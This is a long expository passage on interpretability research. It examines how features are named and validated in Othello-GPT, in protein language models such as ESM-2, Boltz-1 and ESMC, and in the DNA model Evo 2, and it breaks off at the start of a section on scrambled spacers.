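The label "spider" was wrong for a feature that responds to spider webs, but it was the right kind of label. A researcher's whole set of categories can also be wrong, as happened with Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The rules of the game are exact, so a short program can work out what is on every square and settle whether a label applies. Researchers still began with labels that did not match how the network represents the board, and those labels passed two demanding tests before anyone noticed the mismatch.

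### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every trapped disc then turns over to the player's colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so working out the position on the board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

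In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 followed by C4, with no colours and no board. The network received the squares as 60 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to C5. It was trained only to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

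The network could not have done this by memorising games. The researchers trained another copy on data with no games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Probes for "black", "white" and "empty"

To test whether the network's activity encoded the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe took the 512 numbers that make up the network's activity at one layer after a given move, and classified its square as black, white or empty. They tried both linear and nonlinear probes. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each label and picks the label with the largest sum. Their nonlinear probe first computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results, which lets it combine the numbers in ways that a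 single weighted sum cannot.

The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than their 27% error rate on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

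They then tested whether the network uses this board information. They adjusted the network's activity step by step until the probe's output changed for one chosen square, and let the network finish its calculation. For an altered board with *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce.

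### Whose turn it is

The first sign that the labels were wrong came from a single neuron. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when one square was white and the next one along a diagonal was black. On even-numbered moves it responded to the reverse. Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones, so a single description fits every move if the discs are labelled by player instead of colour, because the neuron responds to an opponent's disc followed by one of the current player's own.

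Nanda next trained separate linear probes for colour on odd and even moves. Each was almost perfect on its own moves, and the direction for "black rather than white" in one was nearly the negative of that in the other. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on all moves, labelling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. On the same network, linear probes for colour reached 75.0% and nonlinear ones 98.7%.

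The opening of a game shows how the two sets of labels differ. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4 (letters stand for rows and numbers for columns). Suppose Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white.

| Square | Start (Black to move) | After Black's C5 (White to move) | After White's C4 (Black to move) |
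|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, mine | black, theirs | white, theirs |
| D5 | white, theirs | black, theirs | black, mine |
| E4 | white, theirs | white, mine | white, theirs |
| E5 | black, mine | black, theirs | black, mine |

Neither player flips the disc on E5, so it stays black, but its label changes from "mine" to "theirs" and back as the turn alternates. White's move flips the disc on D4 from black to white, but its label remains "theirs" because the player to move also changes, from White to Black.

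A unit that fires when E5 is "mine" would look unreliable to anyone who checked it against colour. In a game where the disc on E5 stayed black, the unit would fire after every other move. A method that could choose only among "black", "white" and "empty" would score it poorly on all three, and a researcher might conclude that the unit responds to several unrelated things.

### What the nonlinear probe was doing

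The poor results for linear colour probes follow from simple algebra. For a square with a disc on it, let *m* be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1 and white when it is −1. If the network's activity contains *m* and *t* as separate quantities, a linear probe can compute only

*am* + *bt* + *c*

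for some fixed *a*, *b* and *c*. This sum would have to be positive in the two cases where *m* and *t* are equal, and negative in the two cases where they differ. But the two positive cases add up to 2*c*, and so do the two negative ones, so no choice of numbers works.

Whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can still identify empty squares. Li and colleagues report that a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed at random between black and white for the rest would therefore be right about 76% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the linear colour probes in both studies.

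A nonlinear probe can combine *m* and *t*, and Nanda suspects that the probes in the first study learned to do this. The researcher Chris Olah had apparently predicted something similar in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies and had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

So the network's activity contained the information about colour, but the probe did the last step of computing it. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves and replay the whole game itself, and its accuracy would then show only that the activity preserves the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the first study. The poor results on the untrained network make it unlikely that the probe was replaying the game, since that network received the same moves, but they could not show which categories the trained network used.

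The form matters for understanding how the network works because each later layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activity it receives. A layer can get "mine" directly from these sums, but it would need further computation to get "black".

The intervention in the first study did not reveal the problem either, because it worked out a new adjustment for each position and so could succeed with either set of labels. Making a disc black is the same as making it "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's. Nanda and colleagues used a stricter method, adding the same direction for a given square and label regardless of whose turn it was. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same result as the earlier method's. A fixed direction for "black" could not have done this, because it would have pushed the wrong way on every other move.

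So a set of categories can be wrong for a network even when a probe recovers them almost perfectly and edits based on that probe change the output as expected. This differs from the disjunction problem because here the rival names disagree on ordinary data. The researchers had the positions they needed to find the better labels, but had not thought to try those labels.

### Is "mine" also an observer's word?

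"Mine" is as much a human label as "black", since a network doesn't own discs. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and accept that the natural way to describe a feature may depend on who is looking. They imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It could count as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

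The best evidence for "mine" comes from how the rest of the network uses the quantity. Millikan likewise looked for the meaning of the frog's signal in how it is used. The rules of Othello treat the two colours alike. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal, so a network that predicts legal moves does not need to represent "black" as such. Some of the network's attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier moves, use only moves by the player whose turn it is, while others use only the opponent's.

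The neuron that gave the first clue also fits this account. Nanda compared its input weights with the probe's directions and found that it responds mostly to an empty square followed diagonally by one of "theirs" and one of "mine". This pattern makes it legal to play on the empty square. The probe's directions accounted for 64% of the neuron's input, so the neuron may respond to other things as well.

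None of this shows that "mine" is the only correct description. A disc has the colour of whoever last placed it or turned it over. Except for starting discs that have never been turned over, "mine" is therefore usually equivalent to "last changed an even number of moves before the coming one", which mentions neither players nor ownership. The two descriptions can differ after a player has no legal move and misses a turn, because the list of moves does not record missed turns. Positions after a missed turn would be good hard negatives for either name.

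### Later tests of the result

Several later studies support the relative labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a baseline that labels each disc by the player who placed it and ignores later flips. This baseline got the colour labels right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the linear colour probe, so the probe's accuracy gave no evidence that the network tracks the board. For the relative labels, the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%. By Garg's measure, the probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

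Garg's comparison is more informative than the untrained control of Nanda and colleagues, which was very easy to beat. It scored only 34–37%, whereas they got 62% without any network by guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in a game. Garg also reports that a nonlinear colour probe recovered only 45% of the available improvement. The original 98.3% would be about 90% on this measure, so the 45% figure probably depends a great deal on how the probe was trained.

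Another possibility is that the network keeps a second copy of the board that the probes missed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by removing the probe's directions from the network's activity and training a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, so a second linear copy seems unlikely.

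Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on variants of the game, including one in which trapped discs disappear from the board. Linear probes with the relative labels worked for each variant. In networks trained on two variants, directions found with one game could edit the board of the other almost as well as that game's own directions. These experiments show that the result extends to other rules, but they used the relative labels from the start and did not repeat the comparison with colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, compared the internal activity of seven language models trained on Othello without using probes. They found that the models had learned similar board layouts, which supports the general claim but does not show how the models label discs.

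"D4 is mine" may not be a basic unit of the network even if the label is right. A linear probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of square and label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with one vector for each square, one for each label, and a shared rule for combining them. Their probe also reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters, and edits based on it left almost no errors. They could also calculate the original 192 directions from it. Naming those directions one by one could miss the structure that connects them.

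Other results limit what the board representation explains. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. The network may use simpler rules when few empty squares are left. It still uses the board, since edits to late positions reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end.

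The training games also matter. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games between human players, and even their best nonlinear probes for it were wrong 9.4% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. In that network, a probe that labels D4 "mine" would be a poor guide to which moves the network predicts.

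## Protein models: names taken from databases and written by language models

For Othello, a short program can check a label such as "mine" against every square of every position. No such program exists for proteins. Biologists learn what the parts of a protein do from experiments and by comparing it with related proteins, and they record the results in databases that have many gaps. Researchers use these databases both to name the features of protein models and to check the names, so a gap can lead them to reject a correct name or to mistake a feature's wrong name for a discovery.

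### What a protein model learns and what Swiss-Prot records

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write each kind of amino acid as a letter, so part of insulin becomes MALWMRLLPLLA, and they call each position in the chain a *residue*. The protein model ESM-2 learns from such strings alone. Its training hides about 15% of the residues in a sequence, and the model predicts them from the rest (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*). Evolution leaves patterns that help the model make these predictions. For example, if two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a change in the other, even when they are far apart in the chain. The model can therefore learn a good deal about structure and function without any description of either.

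Swiss-Prot is the part of the UniProt database that human curators have reviewed. Its annotations mark single residues, such as those that bind a metal ion or carry out an enzyme's reaction, and longer stretches such as *domains*, which recur across many proteins and usually fold on their own. A missing annotation may mean that the protein lacks the site or domain, or that nobody has recorded it yet.

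### Matching features to annotations

Simon and Zou (*InterPLM*, 2024) compared these annotations with features from the smallest version of ESM-2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's six layers, turning 320 neurons into 10,240 features, and scaled each feature to a maximum of 1. They then compared every feature with 433 kinds of annotation. For each pair of feature and annotation, they tried activation thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the one that gave the highest F1.

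Some of these 4.4 million pairs per layer would match by chance, so Simon and Zou split 50,000 proteins in half and counted a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 in both halves. But the split was random, so close relatives could end up in different halves, and a feature that detects a single family would easily pass. In a later study, Setlur and colleagues grouped similar sequences and took at most one protein from each group.

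Simon and Zou also changed how they counted recall. Feature 7653 fires on two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. Its precision was perfect on the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, but its ordinary recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. They therefore counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. The change makes sense if the question is whether the feature recognises the domain. But the name "tyrosine recombinase domain" would mislead anyone who used the feature to find where the domain begins and ends, because the feature doesn't fire on nearly all of the domain's residues.

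By these rules, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 kinds of annotation, and the neurons covered 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated the analysis, no features matched the biological annotations, so the matches depend on what the model learned. The shuffled network still produced hundreds of features that closely tracked single amino acids. This is unsurprising, because even a shuffled network receives a different input for each amino acid, and an SAE can pick up the difference. A name like "cysteine" can therefore be accurate without being evidence of what the model learned in training.

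There are thousands of features and 143 names, so many features share a name. Three features were labelled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", after a barrel-shaped structure in a family of bacterial membrane proteins, and had F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first fires on almost nothing else, but the other two also fire on other kinds of beta barrel, so the label is too narrow for them. If their recall is close to 1, their precision is about 0.66 and 0.44.

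A shared label can also be too broad. Setlur and colleagues found four features whose best match was "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but on one protein the four fired in different parts of that domain. The researchers could tell them apart by geometric measurements of the protein's backbone around each residue, such as curvature and twist. When they gradually reduced one feature with a geometric label, ESM-2's predictions of which residues touch shifted steadily.

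Simon and Zou used an intervention to distinguish two easily confused feature names, "glycine" and "repeating glycine". Collagen-like proteins have a glycine at every third residue. Some features fire on these repeating glycines, while others fire on glycine in general. The researchers gave the model a short sequence with one visible glycine and hid the residue three places later. They then raised each feature at the visible glycine only. Raising the repeat features also made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position, while raising the general glycine features changed the prediction only at the visible glycine. This is good evidence for the name "repeating glycine", because raising a feature that stood for glycine alone should not make another glycine more likely three places later. Simon and Zou chose this pattern because its effect is easy to measure, and they describe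 testing more complex concepts in the same way as an open challenge.

### When a feature fires and the database has no annotation

Feature 939 fires on one residue of the Nudix box, a short sequence pattern found in a family of enzymes. Simon and Zou found one protein that activated it strongly but had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, which their scoring counts as an error. They argue that the protein should have the annotation, because every other protein that strongly activated the feature had it and the surrounding residues looked like known Nudix boxes. InterPro, a database that combines several others, also lists a Nudix motif in the protein.

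Simon and Zou make the same argument for feature 436, which fires on a span of about 80 residues in a domain called peptidase S1. Other databases list this domain in a protein where Swiss-Prot does not. The case for feature 9046 is weaker. It fires on enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, most of which have no annotated binding sites. One has annotated sites next to the residues where the feature fires. They suggest that the equivalent positions in the other enzymes are also binding sites, but say this needs further work to validate.

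If every activation without a matching annotation counts as a discovery, no activation can count against a feature's name. For example, someone who trusted the beta-barrel features' shared label would assume that each unlabelled protein that activated them was a TonB-dependent receptor the curators had missed. Many of these proteins would be other kinds of beta barrel, and the curators would have been right not to give them that label.

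Evidence that a firing is a discovery therefore has to come from a source other than the feature and the database that supplied its name. InterPro is such a source in the Nudix case, but its entry confirms only that the protein contains the motif, not that the feature fires there. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, asked why the protein lacked an annotation. They wanted to know whether BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have supplied it, or whether it was already in TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt. If so, the feature's name would not be wrong, but biologists could have learned the same thing from a routine search.

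A few chosen examples also can't show how often the inference is right. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated the search and reported at least 491 missing "topology" annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains largely by their structure. Topology here roughly means the overall fold. Their pipeline compares features with more than 20 sources of annotation, has a language model write descriptions, and aligns the three-dimensional structures around the places where a feature fires.

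The structural alignment helps most in telling an error from a discovery. If an unannotated protein has the same local shape as the annotated ones, there is evidence beyond the feature itself that a topology label is missing. A shared shape is weaker evidence of function, since proteins with the same fold can do different jobs. Silberg and colleagues also looked at unannotated proteins known only from DNA collected in the environment. Of their 10,240 features, 615 fired on consistently similar structures in these proteins, so this kind of support was available for about 6% of the features.

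*CATHe* predicts missing CATH labels directly from a protein model's activity. The study labelled 4.62 million domains that CATH had not classified, keeping only predictions with an expected error rate below 0.5%. To check the labels for a subset of human proteins, the researchers compared structures predicted by AlphaFold2 with known structures from the assigned families. This confirmed 90.86% of those labels. Some of the other 9% may be correct labels on badly predicted structures, but readers could not have predicted from the expected error rate alone that so many would fail the check.

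Researchers could get a similar figure for a named feature by taking a random sample of the unannotated proteins on which it fires and checking them by structure or experiment. They would also need to check similar proteins on which it doesn't fire. If InterPro listed a Nudix motif just as often in the proteins on which feature 939 doesn't fire, its entry for the first protein would not be evidence that the feature detects the motif.

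### Descriptions written by a language model

Swiss-Prot supplied names for fewer than 20% of the features across ESM-2's layers. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, and asked what the proteins had in common. To test a description, they had Claude use it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

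This figure is high, but the test used only the highest value in each protein, so a description could score well by naming the right family of proteins even if it was wrong about which residues activate the feature. Claude also received database information about the proteins it was judging, so it could do well by recognising their family.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tests descriptions at the level of residues. It separately assesses whether a feature's examples have anything in common and whether a given description of them is true, two questions that a single prediction score combines. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Jedryszek and Crook used an SAE with 2,048 features from one of its middle layers and ran it on 196,175 residues from Swiss-Prot proteins. They counted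 a feature as firing when it reached 60% of its highest value. They sampled 150 features that are active fairly rarely, and 141 remained after they removed those that were active too widely or in too few proteins.

For the first question, Jedryszek and Crook used an odd-one-out test. In each trial, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they call the judge, received five stretches of 33 residues with some residues highlighted. Four came from places where the feature was active, and the fifth, the "intruder", came from a place where a different feature was active. The judge had to pick the intruder without seeing any description of the feature. A feature passed if the judge was right in at least half of its trials, compared with a fifth for random guessing.

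Small details of the set-up had large effects on accuracy. In an early version, the judge could write only 16 tokens (words or parts of words), and its accuracy was 0.17 even on 20 features known to track single amino acids. With 512 tokens, its accuracy rose to 0.97. Without those known cases, the low scores would have looked like proof that the features had no meaning. If the researchers had highlighted random residues in the intruder, a rule based only on the positions of the highlights would have been right 80% of the time. They instead copied the pattern of highlights from one of the feature's own examples, which reduced the rule's accuracy to chance.

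Of the 141 features, 17 passed. Jedryszek and Crook then replaced the judge with a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted. Over all 5,640 trials, the rule was slightly more accurate than the judge (0.363 against 0.343), and 16 of the 17 features also passed under the rule. The judge had also received each protein's name and nearby Swiss-Prot annotations. But in 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other four stretches, the judge's accuracy was 0.153, no better than guessing.

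The instructions probably contributed to this, since the judge was supposed to start with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid. A pass mostly showed that a feature's highlighted residues were the same amino acid. Simon and Zou found features like that even in a network with shuffled weights. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with matching amino acids to test for biological context.

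### Comparing a histidine with other histidines

The second question was whether the descriptions were true. In a separate step, the same language model had written a one-sentence description of each feature. Most made two claims, one about the kind of amino acid and one about its surroundings, as in "cysteine in zinc-coordinating motifs". Before calculating any results, the researchers matched each claim by hand with something they could check in the annotations, the sequence or the predicted structure.

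All 17 claims about amino acids were correct, which was expected because the language model could see which residues were highlighted. Sixteen of the 17 descriptions also included a claim about the surrounding context, and 11 of those claims were correct.

The result for context depends on what the feature is compared with. Proteins mostly hold zinc ions in place with cysteines and histidines, so a feature that fired on random cysteines would still fire at zinc sites far more often than a feature that fired on random residues. Jedryszek and Crook therefore compared each feature only with residues of the kind its description named:

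enrichment = (share of the feature's firings on that amino acid that are in the named context) ÷ (share of all residues of that amino acid that are in the named context)

An enrichment of 1 means that the description's claim about context adds no information beyond the name of the amino acid. A claim held if the whole 95% confidence interval for its enrichment was above 1. The table shows six of the results.

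| Description | Share of firings in the named context | Enrichment | Claim about context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif | 0.53 | 114 | held |
| Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 0.70 | 13.0 | held |
| Cysteine in zinc-coordinating motifs | 0.48 | 8.9 | held |
| Glycine in loops | 0.68 | 1.13 | held |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 0.29 | 0.94 | failed |
| Leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix | 0.06 | 0.77 | failed |

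The HRD motif is a run of histidine, arginine and aspartate at the active site of protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. The feature fired on 17 residues in the whole collection, all of them histidines and nine of them in the motif. This is a 4,516-fold enrichment compared with all residues. A factor of about 40 arises because only about one residue in 40 is a histidine. The remaining factor of 114 is the evidence linking the feature to the motif.

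The name "HRD histidine" is not accurate, despite an enrichment of 114. It has a precision of 0.53 and, because the collection contains 23 HRD motifs, a recall of only 0.39. Its F1 is about 0.45, which would fall just short of Simon and Zou's cut-off of 0.5. In proteins that contain the motif, the feature fired only on the motif's histidine, so the other eight firings were all in proteins without it. Examining those eight histidines could help in finding a better name.

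Four features had descriptions that mentioned zinc, including one that narrowly failed the odd-one-out test. Their enrichments were about 6 to 13 among histidines and cysteines, compared with 23 to 79 among all residues. For two of the four, fewer than half of the firings on these amino acids were at annotated zinc sites. The other firings could be errors or could be at zinc sites missing from the annotations, and the enrichment can't distinguish between the two.

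The claim about glycine held, but with an enrichment of only 1.13, so "in loops" is true but barely informative. The proline feature fires on 86.5% of all prolines, so "proline" alone would have been a better name. Two of the five failures are less clear because they rest on only four and seven firings in the named context, too few to refute the claims.

The test was also not fully independent, because the language model had seen Swiss-Prot annotations near the highlighted residues when it wrote the descriptions. Removing the proteins it had seen changed none of the results. A stricter check removed every protein that had supplied an example for a feature, including those the language model had not seen. This left the HRD feature with two firings, neither on an HRD histidine, so the collection is too small to confirm the most striking result on new proteins. Jedryszek and Crook note that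 only an intervention could show whether Boltz-1 uses any of these features.

### Features that reappear in a second dictionary

Retraining an SAE from a different random starting point gives a different dictionary. A feature that appears in both seems less likely to be an accident, and earlier work had found such features easier to interpret. Jedryszek and Crook matched each feature with a partner in each of two other dictionaries and defined its *stability* as the average similarity between its direction and its partners' directions, where 1 means identical.

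Stability appears to help predict which features will pass the odd-one-out test. Of the 17 features with a stability of at least 0.5, nine (53%) passed, compared with 12% of all 141 features. Testing only the stable features would take 1.9 tests per success on average, instead of 8.3.

But the odd-one-out test and stability both mainly favour features that track an amino acid. Of the 17 features that passed the test, seven responded at least weakly to many occurrences of their amino acid, and six of these were above the stability cut-off. The other ten responded to their amino acid in particular contexts, and only three of them were above the cut-off. Yet those ten had the better-supported descriptions, with nine correct claims about context, compared with two out of six for the other seven. The features with the most specific names in the study, the four zinc features and the HRD feature,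 all fell below the cut-off, with stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41.

A simpler filter worked better and needed no extra dictionaries. It selected the 25 features that had at least half of their firings on one amino acid, and these included 14 of the 17 that passed. The researchers thought of this filter after looking at the same 141 features, so it still needs to be tested on others. All of these results come from one layer of one model with one judge, and the group of features was chosen after an earlier comparison had found no effect of stability.

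### A description for every feature

Other groups describe features on a much larger scale. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, has released an SAE with 16,384 features for its protein model ESMC. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* offers users "agent-generated feature descriptions". *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system of several GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features. The descriptions include 3,096 of structural motifs, 2,984 of binding sites and 1,189 of catalytic functions.

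Biohub's event page *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* reports "16,384 features that organize protein biology across every level of complexity". That number is the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose before training. A language model asked to describe each entry will normally describe all of them, so the number of descriptions is no evidence that the features have clear meanings.

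Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) reports that Biohub's atlas, built with these models, maps 6.8 billion protein sequences to functions. Feature values for all of these sequences are available for download, so a mistaken description of a feature could affect how people interpret every protein in the atlas that activates it.

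Hu and colleagues used the descriptions to explain predictions. They first used the features to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. The simplest version of their method was right for 78.9% of test proteins, close to the 80.5% for a BLAST search. They then looked up the descriptions of the most informative features for each broad class of enzyme. The description of the top feature for hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, mentions the "catalytic triad", a well-known arrangement of residues in many of these enzymes. Hu and colleagues conclude that the features driving the predictions have a mechanistic interpretation.

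The accuracy of the predictions does not support the descriptions, because the classifier uses only the features' numerical values and would be equally accurate if the descriptions were shuffled. The fit with textbook biochemistry is some evidence for them, but a feature that recognised only one large family of hydrolases could fit just as well. The hydrolase feature also reduces the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase by less than 5%, so it can be only a small part of any explanation.

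### Labels that have to beat an untrained dictionary

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) follow a much stricter rule in *RumiFold*. RumiFold is a chat model that they trained to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about what the proteins do. It answers using a "memory" of numbers that it computed for each residue while folding the protein. They trained SAEs on this memory, also with 16,384 features, and compared the features with Swiss-Prot annotations for 100,000 proteins, which covered 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins.

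This makes about 152 million pairs of features and concepts, many more than in Simon and Zou's study. A feature got a label only if it predicted the concept better than an equally large untrained dictionary did, on proteins that weren't used to choose the label. Of the trained features, 13.7% got a label, compared with 1.1% of the untrained ones. If the untrained rate shows how many labels arise by chance, about one in twelve labels on trained features could be accidental. Some features may also lack a good label because of gaps in Swiss-Prot.

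This control compares a trained dictionary with an untrained one, whereas in *InterPLM* Simon and Zou shuffled the protein model's weights and trained a new SAE on the result. Their control shows what a network produces without learning. The comparison here shows what training the dictionary adds, but not how many labels an SAE would get on a protein model that had learned nothing.

The number of features that get a name depends heavily on the naming rule, as the table shows. The counts come from different models and layers, so only large differences between them mean much.

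| Source | What a feature needs to get a name | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | A description from a language model | 100% |
| Setlur and colleagues, layer 4 | The local shape of the protein predicts firing better than in shuffled data | 93% |
| Setlur and colleagues, layer 4 | The same, with a score above 0.3, where chance is about 0.01 | 17% |
| Simon and Zou | An F1 above 0.5 in both halves of the data | up to 25% |
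| Lu and colleagues | A better prediction than an untrained dictionary gives | 14% |

The two rows for Setlur and colleagues describe the same features. Most of these features are linked to local shape more strongly than chance would explain, but fewer than one in five have a link strong enough to be of much use in predicting where the feature will fire. Lu and colleagues also applied their rule to an SAE trained on the output of ESMC, which RumiFold takes as its input, and 21.3% of that SAE's features received a label. This figure suggests that many of the 16,384 published descriptions would be hard to confirm from existing annotations, although the SAE used a different layer from Biohub's. A description can also be right about something that Swiss-Prot lacks.

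### Most labelled features recognise a family

Lu and colleagues report that most of their labelled features detect a protein family or domain and fire on a few residues of each member. Only about one feature in a hundred is specific to a kind of residue. The best of these, with an F1 of 0.96, fires on histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons in cells. Another, with an F1 of 0.75, fires on cysteines that bond with each other.

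Shared ancestry complicates every name that mentions a function. Members of a protein family descend from a common ancestor, so they tend to share sequence patterns, shape and function. If a feature activates on one family of kinases, the names "kinase", "binds ATP" and "transfers phosphate" could all fit it about equally well, and testing more proteins from that family would not help to choose between them.

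The reviewers on PREreview suggested a better test when they asked whether features for functional sites respond differently to relatives of a protein that have lost the function. If a feature for an active site still fires on an enzyme's inactive relative, it is probably recognising the protein family rather than the function. Unrelated proteins that evolved the same function independently would also be useful, because a feature that tracks the function should fire on all of them.

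Lu and colleagues did not ablate or steer any of their SAE features, but they ran a similar test on the model as a whole. In 1,448 enzymes that RumiFold had correctly described as catalytic, they replaced the residues that carry out the reaction, along with their neighbours, with the amino acid alanine. RumiFold's answer changed for 32% of the enzymes, compared with 3% when they replaced the same number of other residues. The model therefore does use the catalytic residues. But it still described the other 68% as catalytic, and the researchers point out that a mutated enzyme still has the fold and family of an enzyme.

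## The Evo 2 "prophage" feature in a DNA model

Researchers edited DNA to test a feature of the DNA model Evo 2 that fires on viral DNA in bacterial genomes. The feature also fires on scrambled letters if they are in a particular place. Mutating an enzyme's active site is a similar test, which helps show whether a model responds to what the enzyme does or only to the family it belongs to.

### Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

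Evo 2 predicts the next base in a DNA sequence. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a 2025 preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training the larger of the model's two versions on 9.3 trillion bases. The data came from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and from *phages*, the viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

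Some phages insert their DNA into a bacterium's chromosome, and the cell copies it along with its own. The inserted DNA is a *prophage*. Prophages mutate and lose genes, so bacterial genomes also contain many remnants of them.

Many bacteria keep much shorter pieces of phage DNA in a *CRISPR array*, which is part of their immune system. In an array, copies of one short sequence, the *repeat*, alternate with *spacers*, which all differ. The cell has copied the spacers from phage and other foreign DNA. A spacer is only a few dozen bases long, while a prophage may contain dozens of genes.

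The feature comes from an SAE with 32,768 dictionary entries, of which 64 on average are non-zero at each base. The interpretability company Goodfire and Evo 2's developer, the Arc Institute, built the SAE for the smaller version of the model. They chose layer 26 of 32 because its features looked the most interesting on a first inspection, according to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*.

### Finding the feature by subtraction

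Brixi and colleagues found the feature with *contrastive feature search*. This method takes each feature's average value inside the annotated regions, subtracts its average outside them, and keeps the features with the largest differences. The table shows an invented example with three features and eight bases.

| Feature | Values inside prophages | Average | Values outside | Average | Difference |
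|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 5, 6 | 6 | 5, 6, 7, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 8, 0, 8, 0 | 4 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Feature A has the highest average inside prophages, but its average is just as high elsewhere, perhaps because it responds to bacterial DNA in general. Subtracting the average outside prophages therefore removes it. Feature C then ranks first because its values are larger than B's, even though B is the better prophage detector. B fires on all four prophage bases and nowhere else, whereas C misses two of them and fires once outside.

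When Brixi and colleagues searched for features of human genes, they penalised firing outside the annotated regions. They added up a feature's values inside those regions and subtracted three times its values outside. In the example, B would score 4 and C would score 16 − 18 = −2. For prophages, they used the simple difference.

The search for the feature used stretches of 100,000 bases from 100 randomly chosen genomes, each centred on a region that the program geNomad had marked as phage. The feature with the largest difference was f/19746. Its average value was also higher in the marked regions than in bacterial stretches of the same length from the same genomes. But this second comparison appears to use the same 100 genomes as the search, so it adds little evidence. It also compares averages, which do not give the feature's precision or recall.

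### Firing on scrambled spacers

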